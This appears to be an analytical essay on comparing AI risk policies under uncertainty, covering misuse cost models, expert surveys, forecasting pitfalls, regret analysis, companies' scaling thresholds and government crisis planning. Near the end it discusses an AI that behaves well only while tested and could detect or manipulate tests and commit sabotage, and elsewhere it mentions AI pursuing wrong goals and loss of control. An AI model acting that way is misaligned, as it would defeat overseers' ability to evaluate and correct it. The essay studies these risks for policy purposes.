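To estimate the effect of a safeguard, the analyst has to run the model a third time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies this method to an AI company that is deciding whether to release an assistant. The company estimates the risk if it doesn't release the assistant, if it releases it without safeguards, and if it releases it with them. To get the last figure, it measures how long people need to find a way around the safeguards and estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. The table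 shows the same comparison for three possible measures against ransomware.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | $100 million | |
| AI, no new measure | 2,400 | 7.5% | $360 million | |
| AI company blocks most deceptive emails, so they work 30% of the time | 2,400 | 5.5% | $264 million | $96 million |
| AI company closes suspicious accounts, so 100 groups make 12 attempts each | 1,200 | 7.5% | $180 million | $180 million |
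| Hospitals keep offline backups, so only 10% can't restore their files | 2,400 | 3% | $144 million | $216 million |

A company asking whether its assistant is safe to release would compare the $264 million in losses that remain after blocking emails with the $100 million that attacks would cost without the assistant. A regulator asking what the blocking achieves would compare the $264 million with the $360 million that would be lost without blocking. The regulator might also notice that backups, which the AI company has no power to require, reduce losses more than either of the measures the company controls.

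Some of these comparisons are more certain than the totals. Backups reduce the damage by 60% whether there are 120 criminal groups or 12, just as the ranking of the water filters didn't depend on how toxic the solvent was. But a regulator deciding whether backups are worth their cost still needs the dollar figure, which depends on every factor in the model.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a different use for the results. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance. The comparison would show whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but not which measure is best. If the limit were $200 million a year, closing accounts and requiring backups would both keep the risk within it.

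### Where the judgment enters

The fifth step is the most difficult. Murray, Barrett and colleagues show experts a task from a standard test and ask them to imagine that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with this AI would be to succeed at, for example, getting into a network. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and recalculates the yearly damage, which produces a range of totals. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

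The method's main trial is in cybersecurity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of different attacks. In seven, they estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk. No single factor explained the increase across the nine models, so a measure that works well against one kind of attack may do little against another.

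Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the scenarios. To save time, the team also had language models play the part of experts, and one human checked their answers for implausible values. The models' probability estimates mostly agreed with the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower. The humans also disagreed with each other most about these quantities. The models' answers expressed less uncertainty than the humans' did. The team advised against using the exact figures for decisions yet, which seems right.

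Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention by giving him 12 probabilities from the version without AI, three of them false. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about the estimates based on past attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can estimate what criminals would do with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

For a regulator, the larger gap is that the experts estimated how much AI adds to the risk, but not how much a safeguard would reduce it. Somebody would have to ask them about each measure and how attackers would respond to it. In the hospital example, suppose the groups react to the blocked emails by using AI to search for software flaws, and attacks using those flaws then succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%. Annual damage would then be $348 million, so blocking the emails would save $12 million a year instead of $96 million.

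People can also respond to a policy in ways that reduce risk. If more attacks fail, for example, some groups may give up. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

Catastrophes are harder to model than ordinary crime. The method accounts for experts' uncertainty about the average damage but not for rare attacks that do a thousand times the average, so it probably underestimates the total damage when such attacks are possible. Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately. They also chose scenarios that resemble past attacks, which they think is reasonable for estimates covering the next 12 months. An analyst studying loss of control of an AI has neither past cases nor a non-AI version of the risk to start from.

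### Asking a panel to imagine mitigation

Asking experts to estimate the whole effect at once is much quicker. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

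For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which organisations and governments take no additional AI-specific measures, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations".

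Under business as usual, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, their average was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table gives some of the larger changes.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
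| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the first row, the estimated risk from dangerous capabilities falls by almost half, but Saeri and colleagues told the experts only that organisations and governments would "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". They kept the description short because they thought more specific figures, such as a share of GDP, might skew the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different sets of policies. One may have pictured company safety tests and another an international licensing system.

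The word "cost-effective" is a further problem. A measure that doesn't reduce the risk can't be a cost-effective way of reducing it, so the wording partly required the experts to assume that the measures would work. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that all 24 estimates fell.

The comparison between risks is also hard to interpret. The probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks with the highest initial estimates, perhaps because the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce. But people may already have been working on them, or the high estimates may have had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations.

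"Business as usual" is also ambiguous. When the experts answered, the EU AI Act was already law, but the European Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. An expert could reasonably have treated enforcement as an existing practice or as a new measure.

The way the panel was selected probably raised its estimates. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people whom they had identified or other participants had recommended, and 163 of them took part. The other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on such a survey. Experts also rated only risks in their own field, so the 34 to 163 people who rated each risk may have been especially concerned about it. Few of the experts were forecasters with a proven record.

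The definition of catastrophe covers events of very different severity. If averting a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold. Someone who gave cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking of an expensive power failure. The probabilities also can't be added up, because one event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results as if the risks were independent, which would turn 18 risks of 10% each into about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

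They also say that they didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The study is more useful for deciding which risks deserve a closer look than for choosing a policy. A later panel could better address the policy question by randomly assigning experts to consider either an audit law or a licensing requirement, then comparing the two groups' answers.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

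A forecaster could also estimate the risk if a government adopts a specific law and the risk if it doesn't. The nearest published forecasts depend on what AI can do rather than on whether a law is adopted. In the 2023 study of AI sceptics and concerned experts, participants estimated how their forecasts would change after events such as a finding that an AI could copy itself. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti and Halstead on how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI let more science undergraduates make a dangerous virus. Forecasts that depend on a law are harder to make, because governments often pass laws in response to danger.

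Suppose nobody knows whether the situation with AI is alarming or calm. In this invented example, the policy halves the risk either way, but a government is more likely to adopt it after seeing alarming signs.

| | Alarming situation | Calm situation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the government adopts the policy | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without the policy | 10% | 1% |
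| Risk with the policy | 5% | 0.5% |

If a forecaster learns that the government has adopted the policy, the probability of the alarming situation rises from 50% to 80%. If the government hasn't adopted it, that probability falls to 20%. An accurate forecaster would therefore give these answers:

risk if the government adopts the policy = (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 0.5%) = 4.1%

risk if it doesn't = (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 1%) = 2.8%

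An official who compares the two forecasts will think that the policy adds 1.3 percentage points of risk. The forecasts are correct, but the difference between them doesn't measure the policy's effect, because adopting the policy is evidence of danger, just as being in hospital is evidence of illness.

To find the policy's effect, the official has to keep the probability of each situation at 50%, because passing a law doesn't change which situation the country was already in. If the government always adopted the policy, the risk would be (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 0.5%), or 2.75%. If it never did, the risk would be 5.5%. So the policy actually lowers the risk by 2.75 percentage points.

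The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. For example, the alarming situation might be a race between countries, in which governments refuse to restrict their own companies. If governments adopted the policy 20% of the time in the alarming situation and 80% of the time in the calm one, the forecasts would be 1.4% with the policy and 8.2% without it. The policy would seem to remove five-sixths of the risk, although it still removes only half.

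Forecasters can reduce the problem by estimating the risk separately for each situation, with and without the policy, and then averaging as above. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the general mathematics for this, the do-calculus, which distinguishes seeing that somebody has done something from predicting what would happen if they did it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the tools AI risk modellers could use. But forecasters have to know which features of the world affect both the policy and the risk. If they leave out an important one, such as how competent the government is, the comparison can still mislead.

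A simpler approach is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides whether the government adopts the policy, because the result of a lottery isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is. The forecasters still have to judge what the policy would do, though, and nobody can check their answers for both outcomes, because the government will either adopt the policy or not.

Forecasters might do better with outcomes that appear within a year or two, such as the number of serious AI incidents. They would still have to be careful about what they counted, because a law that makes companies report incidents will probably increase the number reported even if it prevents some.

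### An economic model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much a country should be willing to pay to reduce the risk. If officials value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the US's annual economic output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

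This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, therefore adds an assumption about how effective spending is. In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the rest, spending a second year's GDP removes half of what then remains, and so on. After a country has spent n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

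0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ

In the March 2025 draft, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes only the effectiveness of spending.

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
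| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 10% | Nothing |

The best amount is lower at 80% than at 50% because the country can remove most of the removable risk with less money. At 10%, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones doesn't derive any of these percentages from evidence about actual safety measures. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero about a third of the time. That proportion depends on the ranges he chose, which made every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99% equally likely, so it doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that spending would be a waste.

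The large percentages also look wrong on Jones's own figures. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is $10,000 a year for ten years, or about 12% of GDP. Yet the draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP to remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about 4% of GDP a year. This is probably because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If it counted all ten years in the cost, the first dollar spent in the main example would yield about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

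This correction doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful, because the assumption about effectiveness could just as easily be too pessimistic. That assumption implies that the first $29 billion, about 0.1% of a year's US GDP, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. Officials might do far better by starting with the cheapest and most promising measures.

It's more useful to start with the cost of a particular programme and calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to break even. A programme that cost 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $850 per person. At $10 million per life, it would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0085 percentage points, which is a little under one hundredth of a 1% risk. As with the break-even reductions for the safety rule and the halt, an official would still need a causal model or a panel of experts to judge whether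 the programme could achieve this.

### Comparing policies with imperfect models

In a September 2026 report based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues observed that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk describe scenarios without giving probabilities, which makes them hard to use for weighing policy options. Quantitative models are meant to fix this, but the report describes many unsolved problems with them. Several of its authors helped develop the models it discusses, so it isn't an outside review, although they are frank about the models' weaknesses.

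The factors in a risk model tend to move together. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A model with 5 factors has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 10 factors has 45. Most current models ignore these relationships because estimating them would take even more expert judgment. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more accurate without making it more reliable.

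Nobody can check these estimates against past catastrophes, but analysts can at least use a tool such as a tornado diagram to see which uncertain inputs could change the conclusion.

Jackson and colleagues think regulators will need several models, because a model that is good at showing whether an AI has crossed a danger threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. They also suggest that agreement on how the options rank may matter more than an accurate estimate of the damage. If two models built on different assumptions both rank backups above closing accounts, and closing accounts above blocking emails, a regulator has some reason to trust the ranking even if their estimates of the total damage differ. That reason is weaker if both models rely on the same experts or the same tests of AI ability.

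A ranking of the measures doesn't show whether any of them is worth its cost. Suppose a second model of the hospital attacks has half as many criminal groups in every row and is otherwise the same. The ranking doesn't change, but backups now save $108 million a year instead of $216 million. If they cost $150 million, the regulator should require them under the first model and require nothing under the second.

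## What can be done when the effects of the options cannot be estimated?

Officials can't compare expected values if nobody can defend a probability for the danger or for a policy's effect on it. For this kind of deep uncertainty, the National Academies appendix suggests looking for a robust option, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures, whichever is most likely.

### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

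Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which analysts make a best estimate of the future and recommend the policy that suits it. Anyone who dislikes the policy can then dispute the forecast. RAND's method starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

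1. Officials and other interested people list their goals, their options and the things they don't know.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They compare the options' strengths and weaknesses. If none is good enough, everyone returns to the first step and revises the options.

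In 2007 RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 model runs with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

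The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 runs. The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, but only three mattered, and only in combination. Costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

The agency could then look for ways to cope with that combination. One was to keep the plan but check the gap between supply and demand every five years, and take corrective action if it passed a preset limit. With this change alone, the plan failed in only about 30 runs. The agency also chose to invest early in recycling and in storing surplus water for dry years, which cut the failures to 25. A larger package would have removed almost all of them but been harder to carry out.

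RAND was reporting on its own method, and the failures happened in a model, so the case doesn't show that anyone got cheaper water. Failing in 120 of 200 runs also doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the method doesn't weight runs by likelihood. But the agency improved its plan a lot without first settling how the climate would change. According to RAND, the new plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

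The method can also expose an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from zero to 100% and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any level above zero, and Congress renewed it.

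An analyst of AI risk would have more trouble with the second step. A water model can use well-understood facts about rain and groundwater, but nobody has a comparable model of how audits affect the chance of losing control of an AI. The analyst could treat the effect of audits as another unknown and try every value from no effect to a 90% reduction in risk. This would show how well audits have to work, but every option might fail in a large share of the futures. According to the National Academies appendix, some problems have no robust solution, and robust strategies tend to be conservative because they have to do reasonably well even in the worst case.

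### Regret

RAND's analysts often compare options by their regret. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines an option's regret in a given future as the difference between its result and that of the best option in that future. The statistician L. J. Savage had earlier proposed that people who are vague about probabilities choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

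Suppose a government is choosing between no new rule, audits and a licence for AI developers. The table shows invented figures for each option's net result in three futures, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Mild future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret | Largest regret without the severe future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 (0) | -40 (30) | -400 (320) | 320 | 30 |
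| Audits | -5 (5) | -10 (0) | -250 (170) | 170 | 5 |
| Licence | -60 (60) | -30 (20) | -80 (0) | 60 | 60 |

In the severe future, for example, the licence does best at -80, while audits end at -250, so the regret for audits is 170. Savage's rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the licence, at 60. But if the officials exclude the severe future as too far-fetched, the rule picks audits, whose largest regret is then 5.

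Choosing which futures to include can affect the decision much as assigning probabilities would, even though nobody has stated any. Leaving out the severe future is like giving it a probability of zero, while including it gives it full influence, whether its probability is 1% or 50%. If the mild and moderate futures are equally likely, an official who goes by expected values would choose audits if the severe future had a probability below about 18%, and the licence if it were higher. At 1%, the licence would cost about $35 billion more than audits on average, but an official using Savage's rule would still choose it.

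The list of options can also change the result. Suppose a company proposes subsidies for faster AI development, which would gain $150 billion in the mild future but lose $200 billion in the moderate one and $500 billion in the severe one. Their largest regret is $420 billion, so the rule rejects them. But they raise the best possible result in the mild future, which raises the licence's regret there from $60 billion to $210 billion. The largest regret for audits is still $170 billion, so the rule now favours audits over the licence. A company could therefore defeat the licence by proposing an option it knows nobody will choose.

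Lempert and colleagues mention other faults that Savage himself described. People can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to each future, and a view held by few people counts as much as one held by many. Savage meant the rule for cases where everyone is sure that the largest loss from some of the options would be acceptably small. A choice involving an AI catastrophe may not meet that condition.

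The RAND team therefore looks for options with small regret across many futures and many people's values, rather than applying the rule mechanically, and tells officials in which futures their chosen option does badly. It also advises analysts to include doubtful futures at first and remove them later if they prove implausible, because leaving out a future can damage the analysis more than including an impossible one. This is sensible advice for a search, but any doubtful futures that stay in can change which option is chosen. In the table, a single one changes the choice from audits to a licence.

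### Deciding in advance when to change course

The water agency improved its plan most by agreeing to monitor conditions and respond to what it observed. An adaptive plan specifies in advance which observations will trigger which actions. Officials can then start with a cheap measure without committing to keep it whatever happens.

In the AI example, the government could start with audits and introduce the licence if serious incidents passed a preset number. Suppose this plan produced -6 in the mild future, -11 in the moderate one and -130 in the severe one, where some harm happens before the licence takes effect. Its largest regret would be 50, which is lower than the licence's 60. Without the severe future, its largest regret would be 6, almost as low as that of audits. But if the warning came late and the severe result were -200, the largest regret would be 120, and the government would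 have done better to start with the licence.

AI companies have adopted plans of this kind, known as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified level of capability, the company will apply specified safeguards. The company doesn't have to predict when a model will reach that level, but someone has to be able to tell when one has, and the company has to keep its promise.

### What happened to the companies' thresholds

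Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with safeguards, and Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. When announcing the policy's latest major revision, Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success and said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

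The triggers worked less well. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

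The same problem arose with a threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The company added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. Many of the stronger safeguards have become recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic kept its existing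 safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, retains the appendix on competitors.

The old pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

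Williams and Freund also explain why the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think a real pause would have been a credible warning that could have prompted others to act.

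Whether a pause by one company helps therefore depends on how others respond. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk and a careless one adds 2 (these figures are invented). If the careful company pauses, its customers move to the careless one, which grows and adds 4 points. The total rises from 3 to 4. But if the pause persuades the government to impose safeguards on everyone, the total falls to 1. On these figures, the pause reduces the expected risk if the chance of this government response is more than one in three. Anthropic's argument depends, in effect, on the chance being lower.

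OpenAI, which calls its upper levels High and Critical, did declare a high threshold crossed. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and according to its launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. So a threshold can lead to action even when the company judges its own model. But OpenAI could still sell the model for other purposes, which made the declaration much less costly than a complete halt. The declaration also doesn't show how much risk the limits removed.

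The water agency had an easier task because it could measure supply and demand, and a neighbouring agency couldn't take its customers if it acted too cautiously. Vague thresholds also make it harder for companies to act together. Mengesha describes experiments in which people pay into a common fund to prevent a climate disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate.

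### Planning what a government must be able to do

Governments could check whether models have crossed thresholds and make every company respond, but someone would first have to work out what staff, powers and equipment this requires. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method borrowed from defence and disaster planning. Officials imagine many different crises, list the abilities the government would need in each, and prioritise those that would help in many of them.

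The August paper uses Britain's experience before COVID-19 to show why officials shouldn't prepare only for the most likely crisis. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated annual probability below 1 in 100,000. Many AI risks could fall outside those limits, or it may be impossible to tell whether they do.

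Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis:

- loss of control of an AI
- concentration of power
- biological attacks
- cyberattacks

They tried to make the scenarios within each kind as different as possible. For loss of control, they varied whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself. They then asked whether each government capability, such as containing a deployed AI, would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

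Officials can apply different rules to the same ratings. One official might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing much harm, while another might count only those in which it could decisively change the outcome. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. But under the rule for decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI systems.

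The team judged that 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute in some loss-of-control scenarios. If that is right, a government with 11 of them could still fail. The team also judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need advance preparation.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities itself, each at most twice, and says its rankings are tentative. Its choice of scenarios also implicitly weights the rankings, as the choice of futures did in the regret table. In an older US planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorism would score 80% on a simple count, however likely terrorism was. Most of the AI scenarios fit a future of rapid progress better than one of slow progress. The method also doesn't show when a government should start paying for a capability it may need later, so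 an official would have to combine it with an adaptive plan.

### Resilience and irreversible harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make a broader case for preparation. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and want the main approach to catastrophic risks to be resilience, which means taking steps before harm happens to limit the damage when it does. Governments could protect whistleblowers, help the people who defend software against attacks, and require companies to report incidents.

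The case for better defences is close to an argument from regret, because they are useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a much more dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would do harm if AI is ordinary, because it would concentrate power and make society depend on a few systems whose failure could affect everyone.

Resilience also matters because prevention is never perfect. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and criminals attempt 50, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The damage then depends on how well people respond.

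But people can respond to a failure only if it leaves them able to. Engineers can restore a city's electricity after a cyberattack, but nobody can restore human control over AI systems powerful enough to prevent it. Mengesha, who also wants governments to prepare for failure, accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that smaller failures would probably come before such a harm. People adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before people let it make important ones, and an AI that lacked common sense or took its instructions too literally would fail that test.

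This reply is persuasive about ordinary mistakes, but less so about an AI that behaves well only while people are testing it. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to show its models won't commit sabotage, because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. The reply also depends on a forecast that people will hand over important work to AI slowly, so an official who chooses resilience to avoid making predictions still has to rely on one.

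Setting a trigger for irreversible harm also requires probabilities. Suppose the government in the regret example has started with audits, receives an unclear warning, and thinks it is in either the mild future or the severe one. Switching to the licence costs an extra $55 billion in the mild future and saves $170 billion in the severe one, so the government should switch if the probability of the severe future is above about 24%. If keeping the audits would instead lead to a loss of $2.5 trillion in the severe future, the threshold falls to about 2%. When the possible harm is worse, a weaker warning justifies acting, and the government has to accept more false alarms.
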